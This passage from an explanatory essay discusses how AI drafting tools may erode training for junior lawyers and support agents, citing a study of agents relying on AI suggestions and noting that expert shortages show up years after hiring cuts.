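These beginners still did the work themselves, with suggestions. A junior lawyer whose firm has a model write the first draft gets less practice. But AI could give juniors more of the quick feedback that builds sound intuition than a busy partner does. A firm might therefore still train good lawyers if it has juniors write their own drafts first and then compare them with the model's. However, each firm has a reason to leave training to others, because it is expensive and a trained lawyer can move to a competitor.

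Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best support agents followed their AI assistant's suggestions more over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. The researchers warn that if skilled workers contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the assistant may be worse at solving new problems.

Payroll records can show within months that firms are hiring fewer beginners, but not yet whether a profession is running out of experts. A firm that stopped hiring juniors in 2025 would not be short of people with ten years' experience until the mid-2030s.
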